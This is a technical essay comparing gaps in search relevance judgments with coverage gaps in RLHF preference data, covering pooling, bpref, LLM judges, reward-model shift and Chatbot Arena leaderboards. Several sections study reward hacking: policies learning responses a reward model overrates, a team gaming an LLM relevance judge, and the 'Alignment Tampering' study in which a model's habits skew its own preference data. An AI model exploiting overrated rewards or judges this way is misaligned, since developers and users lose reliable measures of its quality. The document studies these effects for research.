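The Touché 2020 collection shows how much a shallow pool can leave unjudged. It contains 382,545 arguments from debating websites and 49 questions, such as whether governments should ban bottled water. The original pool used only the top five results from 12 runs. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) tested whether missing judgments explained why BM25 had beaten every neural system on the collection. For each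 of the six systems they tested, more than half of the top ten results had no judgment.

They first removed the arguments' titles and all arguments of fewer than 20 words, because neural systems often returned useless short arguments such as "Pass". They then hired people with debating experience to judge 1,064 previously unjudged results, and 78% were relevant. The table gives nDCG over the top ten results for BM25 and three of the neural systems.

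| System | Original | Short arguments removed | Gaps also filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

Adding the missing judgments roughly halved BM25's lead over DRAGON+, from 0.127 to 0.067, and moved DRAGON+ ahead of CITADEL+. The gaps had put some neural systems at a disadvantage, but BM25 still came first. Its score rose by 0.318 because the original pool had missed many of its good results too.

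### Scoring with missing judgments

Judging more documents is expensive, so researchers have also looked for measures that tolerate gaps. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed bpref, which ignores unjudged documents instead of counting them as not relevant. If a topic has R known relevant documents, then

bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the relevant documents, of (1 − n/R),

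where n is the number of documents judged not relevant that rank above the relevant document. Only the first R of these non-relevant documents count, so n never exceeds R.

Suppose a topic has two known relevant documents, which a system returns at ranks 1 and 5. The documents at ranks 2 and 3 are unjudged, and an assessor has rejected the one at rank 4. Average precision is (1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70. For bpref, the first relevant document counts 1 and the second counts 1 − 1/2, so the score is 0.75. If the two unjudged documents disappeared from the list, average precision would rise to 0.83, but bpref would stay the same.

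Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted up to 99% of the judgments in three TREC collections and found that bpref was more robust than standard measures. But random deletion leaves a smaller but still fair sample. If the judgments are biased, a measure that uses only judged documents keeps the bias. On the two collections of 25 million web pages, bpref and mean average precision ranked systems almost identically. This agreement was less reassuring than it first seemed, because both measures relied on the same judgments.

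Another approach is to sample documents from deeper in the rankings and estimate the scores. Inferred average precision (infAP) uses the judged sample to estimate how many unjudged documents are relevant. Suppose assessors judge all of a run's top ten documents and find six relevant, then judge a random nine of the next 90 and find two relevant. Each of the nine stands for ten documents, so the estimated total is 6 + 2 × 10 = 26 relevant documents. The same reasoning underlies inverse propensity weighting of clicks.

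The estimate of 20 relevant documents in the lower ranks has a standard error of about 12 because it is based on a sample of only nine documents. Averaging over topics reduces such errors. Voorhees warns in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that the quality of the estimates depends heavily on how assessors' effort is divided between ranks, and that a sample drawn from one set of runs may be less suitable for scoring later systems.

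### Choosing the next document to judge

Adaptive methods use the judgments made so far to decide what to judge next. In move-to-front pooling, all runs start with the same priority, and the assessor judges the highest-ranked unjudged document from the run with the top priority. If the document is relevant, that run gets the maximum priority; otherwise, its priority falls. Buckley and colleagues calculated that, with as many judgments as a pool of depth 50 requires, this method would find 79% of the relevant documents in the full pool while judging 48% of the non-relevant ones.

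But finding relevant documents quickly can make the sample less fair. Voorhees describes a topic with 324 known relevant documents on which one run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. An adaptive method with a small budget kept choosing documents from that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents the method found. Some relevant documents from other runs went unjudged, which lowered those runs' scores.

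Voorhees compared this adaptive method with random sampling from different ranks, at an average of 300 judgments per topic. When runs were ranked by precision over the top ten results, one run fell 11 places under the adaptive method, while none fell more than one place under sampling. When they were ranked by mean average precision, the largest falls were two places under the adaptive method and seven under sampling. Neither method was clearly fairer by both measures, but the example shows why she argues for an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one.

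### Judging new documents as systems arrive

The most direct solution is to judge whatever a new system returns. TREC-COVID did this in rounds. To check the first round, Voorhees scored its 143 runs with their original judgments, then again after the second round added more. She ranked the runs by precision over the top five results each time. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.945, but one run moved 33 places.

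Using people for this is slow because they have to judge more documents for each new system. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues proposed an early alternative, which was to build an unbiased set of judgments automatically from the biased ones that pooling had produced. Language models can now judge documents directly.

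*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) compares 62 configurations of a search tool for financial news. GPT-4.1 judged the top 100 documents from each configuration, skipping any that an earlier configuration had returned. This took 766,350 judgments and cost about $800. Judging each configuration separately would have taken almost five times as many judgments.

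One experiment measured the harm from leaving documents unjudged. It compared 11 systems on four public collections and, for each family of systems, treated the documents that only that family had returned as not relevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: ten on TREC-COVID, eight on a financial collection called FiQA, one on a third collection and none on the fourth. Judging the missing documents removed all 19 errors.

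The researchers seem to have counted errors against the ranking from the complete set of GPT-4.1 judgments, so restoring the deleted judgments was bound to restore that ranking. The 19 errors show that missing judgments can change a ranking, but eliminating those errors can't show that the model judged correctly.

A comparison with human judgments is more informative. The two kinds of judgment ordered 191 of 220 pairs of systems (87%) the same way when systems were scored by nDCG over the top ten results. Agreement was lowest, at 78%, on TREC-COVID, which has by far the most thorough human judgments of the four collections. Two of the others have only about one known relevant document per query, so gaps in the human judgments may distort their rankings of systems.

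Using a model only to fill the gaps creates another problem, because the model may give higher grades than people do. In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT gave the top grade to 222 of 917 passages, while people gave it to 23. The researchers removed the judgments that depended on one run, had ChatGPT replace them, and checked how far the run moved in the ranking. Runs with more gaps moved further, because more of their grades came from ChatGPT. The researchers recommend having the model relabel the entire pool, so that its higher grades apply to every system.

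Relabelling everything doesn't help if the judge favours one kind of system. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) describe how a team at TREC 2024 deliberately exploited this by having a language model reorder pooled documents as if it were a relevance judge. The resulting run ranked 5th when another language model judged the results and 28th when people did. This circularity is a particular risk for systems that use language models to reorder results, and Nelson and colleagues tested no such systems.

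Otero and Parapar's remedy is to have people judge the top three results from each system and a model judge the rest of the top ten. They measured how closely the conclusions about which systems differed significantly matched those from the full human judgments, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On the 2019 Deep Learning collection, the top-three human judgments alone scored 0.73, and adding labels from a small Llama model shown examples of relevant documents raised the score to as much as 0.93. On TREC-8, where documents are much longer, adding such labels lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.73 at best. Giving the model a written summary of what counted as relevant, instead of examples, worked substantially better on these long documents.

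## Which responses get compared in preference data

Before an annotator sees a pair of responses, a developer has chosen which models write the candidates and which two to compare. If none of those models would write a certain kind of good response, annotators never label it, much as assessors never judge a relevant document that none of the pooled runs returned.

In search, gaps in the judgments usually make a system with unusual finds score too low, and a system gains nothing by returning documents that nobody has judged. A reward model, by contrast, gives a score to any text, including kinds of response that its training data lacked, and that score can be too low or too high. If it overrates such responses, a language model in training can gain a lot by writing them.

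### Two models that never ask a question

Suppose a user asks how to renew a visa but doesn't name the country. Model X gives the rules for the most popular destination, and model Y lists the rules for five countries. Annotators compare the two on 1,000 such prompts, and Y wins 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to score Y's responses about 0.41 higher than X's. The comparisons leave out model Z, which would have responded with a question about which country the user meant.

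The labels don't show whether people would prefer Z's question. In a simple reward model that adds up a weight for each feature of a response, "asks a clarifying question" is zero for both responses in every pair, so its weight doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Any weight fits the labels equally well, and more comparisons between X and Y wouldn't change that. A reward model built on a language model would score the question by its resemblance to responses in the data. A one-line question may score badly if Y won by being thorough, but well if Y won by not guessing the country.

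Suppose people like the question when the country is missing and dislike it when the user has already named one, but the reward model scores it 1 higher than an answer in both cases. Before training, the model asks a question 1% of the time. In the idealised formula for training on a reward score, that share rises to 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10, where users who named the country nearly always get a pointless question. If the reward model instead scores the question 1 lower than an answer, the share falls below 0.01% at β = 5. This resembles the error in pooling, because a useful kind of response gets no credit.

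Overrating is the greater danger when there are many unfamiliar kinds of response, because strong optimisation favours the kind that scores highest. If 100 kinds are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1, the model will overrate the highest-scoring kind by about 2.5 on average.

### Accuracy on later responses

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that reward models do worse on later data. It describes a chat model that its developers improved in repeated rounds, collecting new batches of preference labels along the way. Reward models correctly predicted only about 55 to 60% of the labels in later batches of "static" chat data and 50 to 55% in "interactive" chat data, compared with 50% for guessing. After the developers added the batch of December 29, 2024 to the training data, accuracy on that batch reached 74.2%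 for static data and 66.9% for interactive data.

New kinds of response may explain only part of the gap, because batches can also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions. To isolate the effect of the responses, a developer would have to keep all three the same and change only the model that writes the responses.

Labels can also go out of date as the model improves. In translation, developers often treat a human editor's correction as the preferred version and the system's original output as the rejected one. *StalePO* (2026) points out that a newer system's raw output can be better than the old corrections in most respects and worse in only a few. Training the newer system to imitate those corrections would then make most of its translations worse. Developers still rely on old corrections because a company that translates millions of segments a month can't pay for new ones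 every time it replaces the model.

A benchmark score may not reveal such problems. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks usually test reward models on other models' responses, while training applies them only to responses from the current version of the model being trained.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the response each model picked as the best of 16. The researchers then used 17 reward models for full reinforcement learning. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, but some of the top scorers gave much worse ones. These had started from a different version of the language model than the one in training, or had learned from a different set of prompts.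 The study didn't vary the source of the labelled responses, so it shows only that accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee good training results.

A reward can also remain reliable when used to train a new model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so it never overstated the fifth model's accuracy. But these tasks had an answer key, so an answer's correctness did not depend on which model wrote it. Judgments of tone or helpfulness may not carry over as well, and longer training would give a model more chances to find responses that the reward overrates.

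*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the error in a model's average reward is at most the reward model's error on labelled responses, multiplied by a factor that grows as the trained model's responses shift away from them. Suppose 1% of labelled responses ask a question, and the reward model overrates those by 3 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the labelled data is 0.03. If training raises the share of questions to 50%, the average error becomes 1.5, although the reward model hasn't changed. The proof assumes that the labelled data could have included any response the trained model might write, so it doesn't cover Z if X and Y never ask questions.

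### Fresh labels and old ones

Theorists call the match between the sampled responses and the ones a developer wants "coverage". *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures it by comparing how much each feature varies in the two sets of responses. If the ideal model would ask a clarifying question half the time, the variance of that feature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the sampled responses ask one only 1% of the time, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller. The coverage number C is the largest ratio of ideal variance to sampled variance for any feature or combination of features, so lower is better.

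They prove that, in the worst case, the error from n labelled pairs shrinks no faster than √(C/n) if all the pairs come from the starting model. A developer therefore needs 25 times as many pairs to reach the same error when C is 25 as when C is 1. On-policy training avoids much of this extra labelling by sampling each new batch from the latest version of the model. If training on the first batch raises the share of responses that ask a question from 1% to 10%, C falls from 25 to about 3, and the next batch contains far more evidence about questions. This process can't start if the model never asks a question.

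Kim and colleagues tested this with DPO, which skips the reward model. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that scored 32.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised the score to 41.3, while three rounds with new pairs from the latest model raised it to 45.4. In a summarisation test, the model trained on old pairs stopped improving early and then got worse.

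Part of that advantage could come from having more data. In the summarisation test, the on-policy model was trained on new pairs for every prompt in each of five rounds, while the other model was trained on the first round's pairs five times. All the labels came from a reward model, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain by paying people for new labels.

Methods that generate new responses during training don't always collect new labels for them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues, under which methods that train on a fixed set of pairs need data covering every kind of response. Methods that generate responses during training need only partial coverage, because they can discover good responses missing from the data. But they usually score these responses with a reward model trained on the old labels, so discovering Z's question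 helps only if the reward model scores it correctly.

When Meta built Llama 2 in 2023, it collected human preferences in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it gathered comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the model, because reward models could quickly lose accuracy on responses they hadn't been trained on. But when Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from earlier versions back to the training data.

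*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adopts a compromise in which the current model generates one batch of responses before training, and these are mixed with existing data. This avoids needing a judge throughout training. Developers could also concentrate fresh labels where they suspect errors. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for responses that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. Those would be natural candidates for human comparison, although nobody seems to have measured how much relabelling them helps.

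### When a model supplies its own candidates

A drawback of sampling candidates from the model in training is that its habits determine which comparisons are possible. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built an extreme example in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its responses were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst.

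Only the chosen response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. People who labelled pairs in the same way produced a similar split, 36% to 1.3%. When the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the version without the word "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with the word in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

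The data contained few good responses that didn't mention AI, so the reward model had little evidence for separating the word "AI" from the quality that came with it. In a control experiment where responses with and without the word were about equally good, choosing the best of 16 responses didn't make the word more common. When the responses with the word were only slightly better, the same procedure raised their share from 11% to 33%.

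A reward model didn't always have to be biased toward the word "AI" to make it more common. Four outside reward models that preferred texts without the word had the same effect, because this model's better responses contained it. To measure the effect of the preference data alone, Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models against reward models built from the skewed data. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, far smaller increases than in the specially prepared model.

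Collecting new labels didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly sampled new responses from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and retrained the reward model. In the second and third rounds, the word "AI" spread as quickly as before. By then nearly all the new responses contained it, so comparing them couldn't show that a response without the word could be just as good. By the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly, but response quality also improved more slowly.

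Adding good responses from another model that seldom mentions AI might work better, because annotators could then prefer some responses that don't mention it. The control experiment makes this plausible, but the researchers didn't test it as a remedy. They also leave open whether such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit arises in ordinary training. The mechanism doesn't require the model to have any information about its training, although the word "tampering" suggests intent.

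### Selection on a public arena

Which responses people compare also matters when the labels are used to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare responses from two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

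"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best score benefits from chance. If 27 identical models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Choosing responses by their reward model scores has a similar effect, because it favors unfamiliar responses that the model has mistakenly scored too high.

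Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone gives an advantage to a company that publishes only its best result.

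The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena says these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes arrive. The estimates seem to measure different things. If a company finds a variant that people really prefer, its higher score is deserved and new votes will confirm it, so only the part of the gain due to chance will fade.

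The tested model must also be the one people can use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly available version.

Some models also appeared much more often than others. In early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. According to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena weights comparisons differently so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. This is the same idea as inverse propensity weighting for clicks.

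Weighting the collected comparisons can't make up for ones that never took place. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, users' prompts had shifted towards mathematics, programming and languages other than English. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. That model's earlier results no longer showed how it would do on the new prompts, but they still affected the other models' scores.

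The 2026 policy includes a promise to publish a list of retired models. Companies can still test several private variants, but the score of a model tested this way is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

### Which corrections carry over

A developer can also update a reward model without new labels by weighting the existing pairs, if they recorded how likely the original model was to write each response. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one response in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. Pairs that resemble what the current model writes then have more influence on the reward model's training.

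Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judges. For a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary training and 73.6% with their method. To stop a few pairs from dominating, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into 1.002. They also changed the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point to one that keeps it close to its latest version. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The weights may therefore have contributed little.

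Even accurate weights can't make up for missing data. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in theory every response has a weight, but rare responses may hardly appear in the dataset. If the original model asks a clarifying question once in 10,000 responses, a dataset of 5,000 pairs will contain about one such question. Developers who buy or download preference data also often lack the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

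Choosing pairs deliberately could fill such gaps. Kim and colleagues describe a way to select pairs before training so that every feature varies enough to estimate its effect, and they prove that training then needs only two rounds. Their experiments don't test this method. It also requires a list of features, and a developer who hasn't thought of clarifying questions may leave them out. Deliberate selection could also produce an unfair sample, as adaptive pooling sometimes did in search. Keeping some randomly chosen pairs would let a developer check for this, but no study seems to have tested this on preference data.

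The simplest way to widen coverage is to sample from more models, as TREC does by pooling runs from many groups. The number of models matters less than how much they differ. Ten models that learned from the same data may all answer a visa question without asking about the country, and adding one that asks would help more than adding ten that don't. Just 100 comparisons between its clarifying questions and another model's direct answers would measure its win rate against that model to within about ten percentage points. No experiment appears to have varied only the range of generating models while holding the number of labels, prompts and annotators constant.

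The "leave out uniques" test from search suggests how to measure a dataset's dependence on one model:

1. Remove every comparison that includes a response from that model.
2. Train a reward model on the rest, and test it on a sample of the removed comparisons.
3. Put the other removed comparisons back, take out an equal number of comparisons between other models, and train and test again on the same sample.
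4. Repeat for each model, treating close relatives as one.

If a reward model's accuracy on model Z's comparisons were 64% without Z in the training data and 72% with it, the reward model would probably do badly on the next model that resembled Z. The developer should also check whether the reward model scores Z's responses too high or too low, because training will make overrated responses more common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes close to this test, since it used a reward on a model that wasn't used to calibrate that reward, but nobody seems to have run the full procedure on preference data.

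The test would share a weakness with the original. If no model in the dataset asks clarifying questions, removing any one model changes little, and the reward model looks reliable. The AQUAINT collection's bias became apparent only because one run worked very differently from the rest. A developer could create such an outlier by instructing one model to respond in ways the others don't, such as asking a question first, and then have people compare a few hundred of its responses with the usual ones.
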